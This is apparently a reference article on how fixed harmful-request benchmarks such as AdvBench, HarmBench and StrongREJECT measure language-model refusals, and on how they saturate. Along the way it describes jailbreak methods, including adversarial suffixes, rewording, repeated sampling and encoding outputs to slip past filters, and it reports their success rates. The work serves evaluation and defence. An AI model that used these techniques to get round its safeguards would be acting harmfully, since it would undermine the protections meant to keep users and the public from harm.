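# Saturation of Fixed Harmful-Behavior Benchmarks on Frontier Language Models

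## How fixed sets of harmful requests test a language model

A harmful-behavior benchmark is a list of requests that a language model should refuse, with a method for checking whether it does. Developers first train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on huge collections of text, some of it objectionable. They then train the models to decline requests for dangerous or abusive material. Since 2023, researchers have tested this second round of training with public benchmarks such as AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. Several of these are now saturated, meaning that nearly all the models compared score so close to the limit that the results no longer distinguish them.

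### The parts of a test

Each entry on such a list is a *behavior*, meaning one harmful goal, usually written as a request or an instruction. The list is a *fixed set* if it stays the same from one model to the next. Testers can send a behavior exactly as written, as a *direct request*, or use an *attack* (also called a jailbreak), which is any way of rewording, wrapping or pursuing the request to make a model comply when it was trained to refuse. A *static* attack uses prompts written beforehand, while an *adaptive* attack changes according to how the model under test responds.

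The model responds to each request, and a *judge* decides whether the response counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model with written instructions, or a simple search for stock refusal phrases. The tester then combines the verdicts into a score.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define these parts formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In their notation, a direct request is the attack that leaves the prompt unchanged. The model includes its settings, among them the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the temperature (how much chance affects word choice) and the maximum response length. They also point out that the list stands in for the whole range of harmful requests the tester cares about, and the judge stands in for an ideal ruling on what counts as harmful, which testers generally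 cannot obtain. Either one can be a poor substitute even when the other is good.

### Counting successes

Results are usually summarized as an *attack success rate* (ASR). According to *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025), this typically means the proportion of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, though usage varies between studies. Much of the variation comes from the choice of denominator.

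Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, take one behavior, generate a number of prompts for it, and divide the successful prompts by the total. That is a rate per attempt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe another common version, in which the attack beats a behavior if any one of several responses is harmful, and the ASR is the share of behaviors beaten. An invented example with four behaviors and five attempts at each shows how far apart the two can lie:

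| Behavior | Attempts | Harmful responses | Harmful on the first attempt? | Harmful at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| B | 5 | 1 | No | Yes |
| C | 5 | 0 | No | No |
| D | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The same twenty responses give an ASR of 20% per attempt and 50% per behavior. A tester who stopped after one attempt at each behavior would have reported 25%. All three figures are correct, but a reported ASR is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how it was calculated.

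Allowing more attempts at each behavior raises the measured success rate even if the attack itself has not improved. If every attempt at a behavior succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 0.01, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, while 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time. They offer the formula only as an illustration. Adaptive attacks build on their own failures and some behaviors are harder than others, so it cannot be used to convert one published rate into another.

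Counting any success among several tries dates back to AdvBench. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the GPT and Claude models on settings meant to give the same output every time. They kept the default settings for Google's PaLM-2, which made its output vary, so they checked eight responses and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful. PaLM-2 therefore had more chances to fail than the GPT and Claude models. They also report an "ensemble" rate, which counts a behavior as a success if any of several attack strings works.

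Some results are reported as a *safe-response rate*, the share of responses that the judge finds not harmful. Laboratories also call it not_unsafe, harmless response rate or safe completion rate. It equals 100% minus the ASR per attempt, so it is 80% in the table above. Subtracting the ASR per behavior from 100% gives the share of behaviors for which the judge found none of the model's responses harmful.

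### How four public lists came about

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test their own attack, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply with the request it accompanies. The benchmark has two parts. The first is a set of 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model reproduce word for word. The second is a set of harmful behaviors phrased as instructions, and this is the set that later work usually calls "AdvBench". Zou and colleagues give a round 500 for the behaviors as well, but Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, count 520.

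A language model generated most of the AdvBench behaviors. The researchers wrote 50 by hand, showed five at a time to a model without safety training, asked it for ten more, and repeated the process. They counted a response as a success if the model being tested made a reasonable attempt at the task. To test whether the attack could overturn a refusal, they chose content that most safety-trained models already declined to produce when asked directly. The AdvBench behaviors were therefore an easy test from the day they came out when sent as direct requests.

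This method of production introduced flaws into the set. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 prompts, about 5%, were requests for bomb-making instructions, and that others made little sense as written.

HarmBench (February 2024) responded to a different problem, which was that researchers could not compare results across papers. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in earlier work on automated attacks, with little overlap between them. They also found that the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may generate, which earlier papers had not standardized, could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only checked for certain phrases. HarmBench fixes that number at 512.

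The set has 510 behaviors in four groups:

- 200 standard behaviors, self-contained requests modeled on AdvBench and a similar 2023 collection;
- 100 contextual behaviors, each a passage of background text plus a request that refers to it;
- 100 copyright behaviors, which call for protected text; and
- 110 multimodal behaviors, which come with an image.

The researchers condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a guide and wrote the behaviors by hand. They then removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The contextual group also addresses the objection that a web search can turn up much of what the older lists contain. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for twenty randomly chosen behaviors from each set, and could find half of the AdvBench sample but none of the contextual sample. The experiment was very small and only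 one person searched, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

For most behaviors, HarmBench uses a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on their own criteria to judge responses. For copyright behaviors, it uses a program that checks whether the protected text appears. Outside the copyright group, a response counts as harmful if the model did what the behavior describes or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. The test should measure whether the model is willing, and a weak model should not look safe because it is incompetent.

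Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT in the same month and took nearly the opposite view. Their complaint was that researchers claimed near-perfect success for attacks whose output would be no use to an attacker. When they tried to reproduce one published attack, which translates the request into a rarely used language, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge therefore grades each response instead of passing or failing it. A language model first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

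score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.625. The average over the list is easy to misread beside an ordinary attack success rate (ASR) because it is not the share of requests that succeeded. An average of 0.125 can mean that one response in eight was fully harmful and the rest scored zero, or that every response was slightly harmful.

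The 313 StrongREJECT prompts fall into six categories with at least 50 in each. About 70% are new and 10% come from AdvBench. Each has a checkable factual answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, and the leading models of the time refused all of them. To test the StrongREJECT judge, the researchers paid five people to grade 1,361 responses. Compared with the human grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.01. The HarmBench classifier also came within about 0.01 of the human grades on average, so on these responses at least, the two definitions of success gave more similar scores than the reasoning behind them would suggest.

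*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) followed in April 2024. Its main aim was reproducibility, because many researchers had withheld their attack prompts or had worked with commercial models that kept changing. It provides a public archive of the prompts, responses and verdicts for each attack. The list is short, with 100 behaviors in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Of the behaviors, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, and 55 are original. Chao and colleagues checked that each behavior is unique and that a model could carry it out in text, because earlier sets contained duplicates and impossible tasks.

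Each harmful behavior also has a harmless partner on the same topic, to test for *over-refusal*, the refusal of legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any of the other three lists.

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to attacks, added 100 harmless examples, and tested six candidate judges on the combined set. The phrase search agreed with the labels 56% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers chose Llama because its weights are public, so no company can change the judge between tests.

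The four lists overlap. StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench both include AdvBench prompts, and the standard part of HarmBench is modeled on them, so good results on several lists are partly redundant. Tests that use the same list may also cover different behaviors. Zou and colleagues themselves ran some experiments on 100 AdvBench behaviors and others on 388, while Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates.

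### Why researchers settled on fixed lists

The older method is manual red teaming, in which people try whatever they can think of to make a model misbehave. It finds real faults, but Mazeika and colleagues object that it scales poorly, and two teams will rarely try the same things.

A fixed list is cheap by comparison. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen attacks on all their prompts and grade the responses in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, partly because the list has only 313 prompts. That is enough to estimate an average score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence, in the worst case. This precision is good enough for developing an attack, but they warn that the list is too small to be a definitive measure of a model's robustness.

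A test with a fixed set of requests is also repeatable if the tester controls the rest of the setup. Chao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for this reason, and StrongREJECT comes with a small judge model that researchers can run on their own hardware.

The main appeal of a fixed set of requests is that it lets people compare models, but these comparisons are also where people most often claim too much. If every model gets the same requests, a difference in the results should reflect a difference between the models. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. The two rates must estimate the same quantity, so a best-of-many rate cannot be compared with a single-attempt rate. Each rate must also measure that quantity accurately, which depends heavily on the judge. Using the same list for every model does not by itself satisfy either condition.

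### Testing the model and testing the product

Most people use a language model through a product, in which other software may inspect the inputs and outputs. Mazeika and colleagues therefore divide defenses into two levels. Model-level defenses change the model or its instructions, through safety training, training against attacks, or the system prompt. System-level defenses add safeguards around the model, most commonly filters that block suspicious requests or responses. The large comparison by Mazeika and colleagues focuses on model-level defenses, while JailbreakBench includes tools for adding a defense around a model and testing the two together.

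A filter outside the model can change a test's result even when the model stays the same. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's public chat page often returned nothing, apparently because a filter had stopped the request before the model processed it. They worked outside the company and had to infer the filter from the page's behavior. The programming interface, through which developers reach the same model, had no such filter. A tester who used the chat page would have recorded the blocked requests as refusals by the model.

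Whether to test the model alone or the whole product depends on the question. If anyone can download a model's weights, the model-level result is the relevant one, because users can leave out the filters. The public risk from a commercial chatbot depends on the whole product, so testing only the model may make the chatbot look less safe than it is.

Products that add a filter to a model are harder to test well. The easy method is to collect prompts that beat the unprotected model and send them again with the filter in place. Chao and colleagues caution that this gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a determined attacker would adapt to the filter. A jailbroken model can also help the user get past a response filter by encoding its answer, which is why Mazeika and colleagues favor combining filters with defenses inside the model. And a filter can always lower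 the attack success rate by blocking more. JailbreakBench flags any defense that leads to refusals on more than 90% of its harmless requests, but a limit that high will catch only the most extreme cases.

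## What saturation means and how it can be measured

A test set helps people compare models only if it has *discriminative power*, meaning it gives different scores to models that differ in what it measures. Saturation is the loss of this power near the limit of the scale. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top-performing models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark *stagnated*. For example, a mathematics test on which the top five models all score about 40% would be stagnated rather than saturated, because a better model could still score much higher.

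Their definition leaves out human performance. Models can exceed human performance and still differ measurably from one another, and good human baselines are often missing. The limits are clear for a list of harmful requests, since a model can refuse all of them or comply with all of them.

### Why a list is not saturated by itself

Saturation depends on the requests, the attack, the judge and the pool of models together. Changing any one of them can spread the scores out again.

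A benchmark item that doesn't distinguish between a few leading models may still be informative in a wider pool. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 chat models, ranging from about a billion to about a trillion parameters. They removed every item on which all the models got the same verdict, since such an item cannot distinguish between them. All 520 AdvBench behaviors remained. That doesn't prove that AdvBench separates these models well, because a single differing verdict is enough to keep an item, and the judge was a simple text search that makes many mistakes.

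The judge determines which responses count as harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate always depends on the way the tester tried to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat the tester had in mind and the sampling, as well as on the model. A judge that flags borderline answers will report more harm from the same responses, and may turn a saturated test into one that separates models.

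### High scores, solved problems and contamination

One model's high score is not evidence that a benchmark is saturated. If one model refuses 99% of the requests on a list and its competitors refuse 60%, the list separates the models very well.

Saturation can mean that the problem is solved, but it doesn't always. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself. Models may cluster near the ceiling of a valid benchmark because they have mastered the task, but if the benchmark is too small or too narrow, similar scores may hide real differences between them. For refusal, mastery would mean that the models reliably decline harmful requests in general, but a list of direct requests covers only one way of asking.

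Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, may cause saturation but is distinct from it. A contaminated list can still distinguish between models, for instance if only one developer trained on it. Models that were never trained on a list may also all refuse its requests because the requests are so blatant. Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in benchmarks with public and private test data, which suggests that secrecy alone does not keep a test useful. This evidence is thin, though, because only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, and most of the 60 test knowledge, reasoning or coding.

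### Saturation at either end of the scale

Models score as safer when harmful requests are direct. Souly and colleagues reported that the leading models of early 2024 already refused every StrongREJECT prompt when asked directly.

A strong attack pushes scores up instead. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 75% to 89% of AdvBench behaviors against five older open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), as judged by the HarmBench classifier. These rates count only the best of up to 25 outputs kept for each behavior. Even at these high rates, the test is not saturated, because a 14-point gap between two models is far too large to be chance with 520 behaviors. If the attack succeeded 99% of the time against all five models, the results would no longer show which of them resists it best.

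Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and in 10% against a safe one. One failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attack instead succeeds in 85% of attempts against the safe model, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If it succeeds in 90% against both, a failure leaves the odds unchanged. An attack success rate (ASR) alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it is only one of the two rates in the calculation.

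### Measuring how closely the top models are packed

Akhtar and colleagues propose an index of saturation that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asks whether the gap is large relative to the uncertainty in the scores:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and m is the effective number of test items. The index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the top scores get closer together. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated.

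The index depends heavily on the choice of m. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and Akhtar and colleagues by default set m to the square root of the number of items so that the largest benchmarks do not dominate. In a hypothetical example, the best model is safe on 99% of a list of 400 requests and the fifth best on 96%. With m = 20, the standard error is about 0.049 and the index is 0.69, just short of "high". With m = 400, as in the ordinary statistical calculation, the standard error drops to 0.011 and the index to less than 0.001, so the same scores look clearly separated.

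In a sensitivity check, Akhtar and colleagues found that only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, when they switched to the full number of items. The ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are, but poor for deciding whether one has passed a saturation threshold. It also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. For harmful requests, looking at the scores is enough to tell which it is.

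### Item response theory

The saturation index works from total scores and treats every item alike. *Item response theory* (IRT), a set of methods from psychometrics, the science of testing people, estimates the properties of each item separately. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes an item, here by responding safely:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b))

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

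- θ, the model's ability, in this case its ability to refuse;
- b, the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing; and
- a, the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

Researchers estimate all three from a table showing which models passed which items. The scale of θ is a convention. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, start by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

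The formula shows why easy items stop being useful. In this example, two strong models have θ = 2 and θ = 3, and every item has a = 1.5. The last column gives z, the expected gap between the two pass rates divided by its standard error. By convention, a z of about 2 or more counts as a reliable difference.

| Items | Pass rate at θ = 2 | Pass rate at θ = 3 | Number of items | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
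| Easy (b = −2) | 0.9975 | 0.9994 | 500 | about 0.8 |
| Hard (b = 2.5) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 20 | about 2.4 |

On the 500 easy items, the weaker model should fail about once and the stronger one usually not at all, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably. A tester would need more than 3,000 such items to reach the conventional threshold, but only 20 hard ones. The two models differ by the same amount in both cases, so the number of items needed changes only because the items do.

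Psychometricians measure how much each item contributes by its *Fisher information*, which in this model is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when the language model has an even chance of passing the item and shrinks toward zero as passing becomes certain. For the language model at θ = 2, a hard item in the example provides about 0.49 units of information and an easy one about 0.006, so one hard item provides as much information as nearly 90 easy ones.

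The difficulty of an item that every model passes can't be measured, since any sufficiently low value of b fits the results equally well. Difficulty is almost as hard to estimate for items with very few failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half were also discriminating in the other. On AdvBench, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. A published list of the "best" items in a nearly saturated set therefore warrants some caution.

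### Can better statistics rescue a saturated set?

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted an item response theory model to six safety benchmarks. Their results suggest that a benchmark can still partly distinguish between models that score near the maximum. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On HarmBench, 19 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and their θ values also varied widely.

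The larger gaps that IRT shows between high-scoring models are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula stretches the top of the scale but cannot add information that the responses do not contain. Anthropic Red Team has 1,000 items, so a model that scores 0.957 failed 43 of them and one that scores 0.999 failed one. The raw scores already show that these two models differ. The estimates of θ are also least certain where the models cluster. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For the 500 easy items in the example above, it is about 0.6 for the weaker model and 1.3 for the stronger, while the true gap between them is 1.

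Spagliardi and colleagues establish that "above 0.95" is a bad definition of saturation, because a long list can still separate the models above that line well. They also warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination hold only for the models in the study, so a request that is hard for the models of 2024 may be easy for those of 2026.

The formula also assumes that all the responses reflect a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption across their eight benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three factors explained 77%. They labeled the three factors *refusal strictness*, *truthfulness* and *contextual harm*.

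HarmBench is in the refusal-strictness group, along with SORRY-Bench, a similar set. Models that do well on these two tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A high θ on HarmBench may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse too much. AdvBench is in a different group, with the health benchmark Health-ORSC. The researchers scored only these two of the eight sets by text matching, so the shared scoring method may explain the grouping as much as the content does.

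### The audit of HELM Safety

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models that combines five benchmarks into one overall score. They wanted to know whether any part of the leaderboard measures a single trait they call *harmful refusal*, the tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests.

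Four of the five benchmarks might measure this: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest. Of the 87 models on the leaderboard, Stewart and colleagues kept the 81 with complete results, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had graded every response on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score.

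Even under this strict rule, three of the four sets had average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Stewart and colleagues call these three saturated. HarmBench averaged 0.67, and they considered it the only set with enough variation to analyze item by item. They kept 398 of its 400 text behaviors, dropping one standard and one contextual request.

#### One ability or several

They then asked whether one ability could explain which models passed which HarmBench items. They fitted IRT models with different numbers of abilities to 80% of the responses, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this on five random splits. They measured error with *log-loss*, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily.

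| Abilities in the model | Average log-loss |
|---|---|
| One, with the two-parameter formula | 0.470 |
| One, in the version that predicted best | 0.322 |
| Three: standard, contextual and copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven, one for each area of harm | 0.255 |

The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The two-parameter one-ability model's 0.470 is suspiciously bad, since an even simpler one-ability model, in which all items discriminate equally, reached 0.330. The two-parameter model probably overfit or fit poorly. But the three-ability model beat the best one-ability model on every split, from all 20 random starting points on each. A separate check of the correlations between items also suggested more than one factor.

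Copyright accounts for a good part of this. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the advantage of separate abilities shrank, with a log-loss of 0.293 for one ability and 0.278 for two. The two-ability model still had the lower log-loss on all five splits. They take this as evidence of some remaining structure in the responses, but not as proof that standard and contextual refusal are distinct traits. That seems right, given that the two abilities correlate at 0.785.

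#### Differences between developers

If HarmBench measured only refusal, two models with the same refusal ability should have the same chance of passing a given item, no matter who built them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models; no other developer had enough models in the pool. The two groups had similar average pass rates, 0.866 for OpenAI and 0.889 for Anthropic. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and looked for items on which the two developers' models differed within a band. To guard against chance findings, they set the threshold for counting a difference by simulating 5,000 tables of results with no such differences.

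When the auditors measured ability with a single HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 items crossed the threshold under one statistical method and 17 under a second. With separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright items, the counts fell to 1 and 2. When the auditors instead matched models within each area of harm, 2 cybercrime items remained under the first method and 4 under the second.

Most of the apparent differences between developers may come from combining different behaviors into one score. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate ability scores come from the same items they are testing, so matching models on them may hide real differences between developers as well as spurious ones. These results cannot show that one developer's models are safer. A comparison of closed and open-weight models found no items over the threshold, even though the closed models passed far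 more often on average (0.776 against 0.507).

#### The limits of the audit

The 81 models are a convenience sample, and their results are not independent because models from one developer share training methods. There are far fewer models than items. The judges are language models with their own biases, and the strict pass rule discards the difference between a middling response and a terrible one. The auditors examined only one benchmark in one release and did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, so their findings apply to HarmBench as HELM scores it. Google employs some of the auditors and funded the work.

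Still, the audit shows that an unsaturated test is not necessarily a good one. HarmBench separates the models, but its single score doesn't show in what way they differ.

### Does an average of 0.92 to 0.94 count as saturated?

The average score alone cannot show whether a benchmark is saturated. If 71 of 81 models pass 98% of the items and the ten weakest pass 60%, the average is 93%, and the benchmark is of little use for comparing the strong models. If the 81 scores are instead spread evenly from 86% to 100%, the average is still 93%, but with 1,000 items most of the models would be easy to tell apart.

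For Anthropic Red Team, the first picture is probably more accurate, since Spagliardi and colleagues found 67 of 77 models above 0.95 in their own analysis. Stewart and colleagues likewise report that almost every model passed almost every item on the three sets. Their pool includes models from as far back as 2023, which probably lowers the averages. A group of only recent leading models would presumably score closer to the ceiling.

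Saturation also depends on the number of prompts, so the same average score can mean saturation on a short benchmark but not on a long one. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, two models with pass rates around 0.93 would have to differ by about seven points before the gap was clearly more than chance. With 1,000 prompts, a little over two points would be enough.

The three sets can fairly be called saturated in the sense that most models in the pool score near the top and few items are left to analyze. It would be too strong to say that the sets cannot separate any of these models. To support that claim, a report would have to give the spread of scores among the top models and the uncertainty of each score, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend for leaderboards in general.

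### When two success rates can be compared at all

All these measures assume that the scores in the table are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that they often aren't, and give examples from published work.

In one comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, the new attack had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The researchers sampled 392 responses to each request for the new attack and picked the one that looked most harmful, but sampled only one response for the rival. In 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time will almost always work at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

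To test how far repetition alone can go, researchers sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model at a very high temperature and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. A list of direct requests can therefore look saturated when testers allow one attempt per request but far from saturated when they allow fifty.

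Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The rate that a tester should expect to measure is then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each system but makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, so the second system wrongly looks less safe.

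Near the ceiling, the judge's false alarms can account for the entire result. If a model never complies, α is zero and the measured ASR equals the FPR. If two models refuse everything, but the judge misreads 1% of the first model's refusals and 3% of the second's, the second will seem to fail three times as often. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Small gaps between nearly perfect models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless the tester has checked the judge on each model separately.

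A benchmark's prompts can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a public list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Models in the original study had complied with between 31% and 52% of the direct requests. Some of the prompts only ask how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts listed under prohibited political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Models should answer many of these prompts, so a list like this may never saturate, however safe models become.

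## Which fixed sets have reached the ceiling, and on which models

Some models refused every direct request on one public list as soon as it came out. In January 2026, a current model from a leading developer still gave unsafe answers to well over a third of the requests on another list. Newer models do not always score higher, and the gaps between developers are large.

### AdvBench in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested five commercial models on 388 AdvBench behaviors in July 2023. When they sent the behaviors as direct requests, Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 produced no harmful responses, so these three models were at the ceiling from the start. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests, and GPT-4, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, complied with 8.0%.

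Many of the 388 behaviors are near-duplicates, so a perfect score on them is less impressive than it sounds. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the next twenty. Mazeika and colleagues later checked AdvBench with software and by hand and counted only 58 unique behaviors in the whole set.

Zou and colleagues developed their attack strings on small open-weight models and sent them unchanged to the commercial models, as a static attack. If a behavior counts as a success when any of four strings works, the ASR was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Direct requests did not distinguish Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2, but under the attack their ASRs differed by up to 64 points.

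Later papers may quote different figures because the original paper is inconsistent. The rates above come from its results table, but its running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. Despite the low rate for Claude 2, Zou and colleagues got harmful content out of it by adding a preparatory exchange before the attack. One of them also raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to nearly 100% by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each behavior on which the attack had failed.

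### HarmBench in 2024

HarmBench allowed a much wider comparison by using one classifier to judge responses from 33 models. The table shows the ASR for seven of them, and the last column gives the highest rate any tested attack reached on the standard behaviors.

| Model | Standard behaviors, direct request | Contextual behaviors, direct request | Standard behaviors, most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
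| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7% | 20% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10% | 52% | 66.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 27% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35% | 62% | 60.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83% | 86% | 97.5% |

Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B reached the ceiling, with perfect scores on the 200 standard behaviors, but the set was far from saturated because other models complied with up to 83% of the requests. Llama 2 70B still complied with nine of the 100 contextual requests, and GPT-4's compliance rate rose from 10% on the standard behaviors to 52% on the contextual ones.

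The Claude and Gemini results reflect both the models and the filters in their APIs, which the testers could not turn off. As far as the testers knew, OpenAI's API had no filters.

The last column also mixes different attacks. Some need access to a model's weights, so the researchers could run them only on the open models. The 81.9% for GPT-4 Turbo comes from prompts that another language model had prepared in advance, using GPT-4 as the target. The same prompts never succeeded against Claude 2.1 on the standard behaviors. Claude 2.1 may have been more robust, but the prompts were also tailored to GPT-4, a close relative of GPT-4 Turbo.

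Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR for direct requests on standard behaviors rose from 16.5% to 35%, while the ASR for a collection of well-known human-written jailbreak templates fell from 25.9% to 2.7%. The November version was more likely to comply with a plain request than with the same request inside a well-known jailbreak. Anyone who tested only the templates would have concluded that the model had become much safer.

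Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and size within a model family, but large differences between families. Training is one reason for these differences. Zephyr 7B's developers tuned it to be helpful but did not train it to avoid harmful output, so there was no reason to expect it to refuse harmful requests.

HarmBench continued to distinguish between models after other sets no longer did. In the HELM Safety audit described above, it was the only one of four sets that the auditors did not consider saturated.

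### OpenAI's standard set

OpenAI has a private set of requests, in several languages, for content that its policies disallow. Language models grade the responses, and the score, not_unsafe, is the share they grade as safe.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document published with the model to describe its training and safety tests, contains the clearest statement that this set is saturated. OpenAI wrote that its recent models perform "close to perfectly" on the standard set, which had become "relatively saturated" and was no longer useful for measuring incremental change. The company planned to stop publishing the results.

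In the card, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor, o3, in one category of personal-data requests and slightly higher in another. OpenAI attributed the first difference to noise and found the second not statistically significant. The set therefore could not show whether gpt-5-thinking handled these requests better or worse than o3.

This judgment applies only to OpenAI's models. Nobody outside the company can run its private set on a competitor's model, so the same requests might still distinguish between models from different developers.

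OpenAI kept to its decision in later releases. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI again gave saturation as the reason for reporting Production Benchmarks, a harder set, and it repeated the explanation for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, groups its disallowed-content tests into challenging prompts and representative prompts.

Compliance rates on representative prompts can't be compared with scores on a fixed set of harmful requests, even when they are near 100%. OpenAI estimated from people's conversations with an earlier model that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, but most of those people were presumably not asking for help with harassment.

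### OpenAI's StrongReject scores

The GPT-5 card also reports a test called StrongReject, which differs from the public benchmark it is named after. OpenAI inserts known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal tests, and its own graders check the responses against its policies. The attack is static, and the scores are safe-response rates, so they cannot be compared with the graded scores of the original StrongREJECT.

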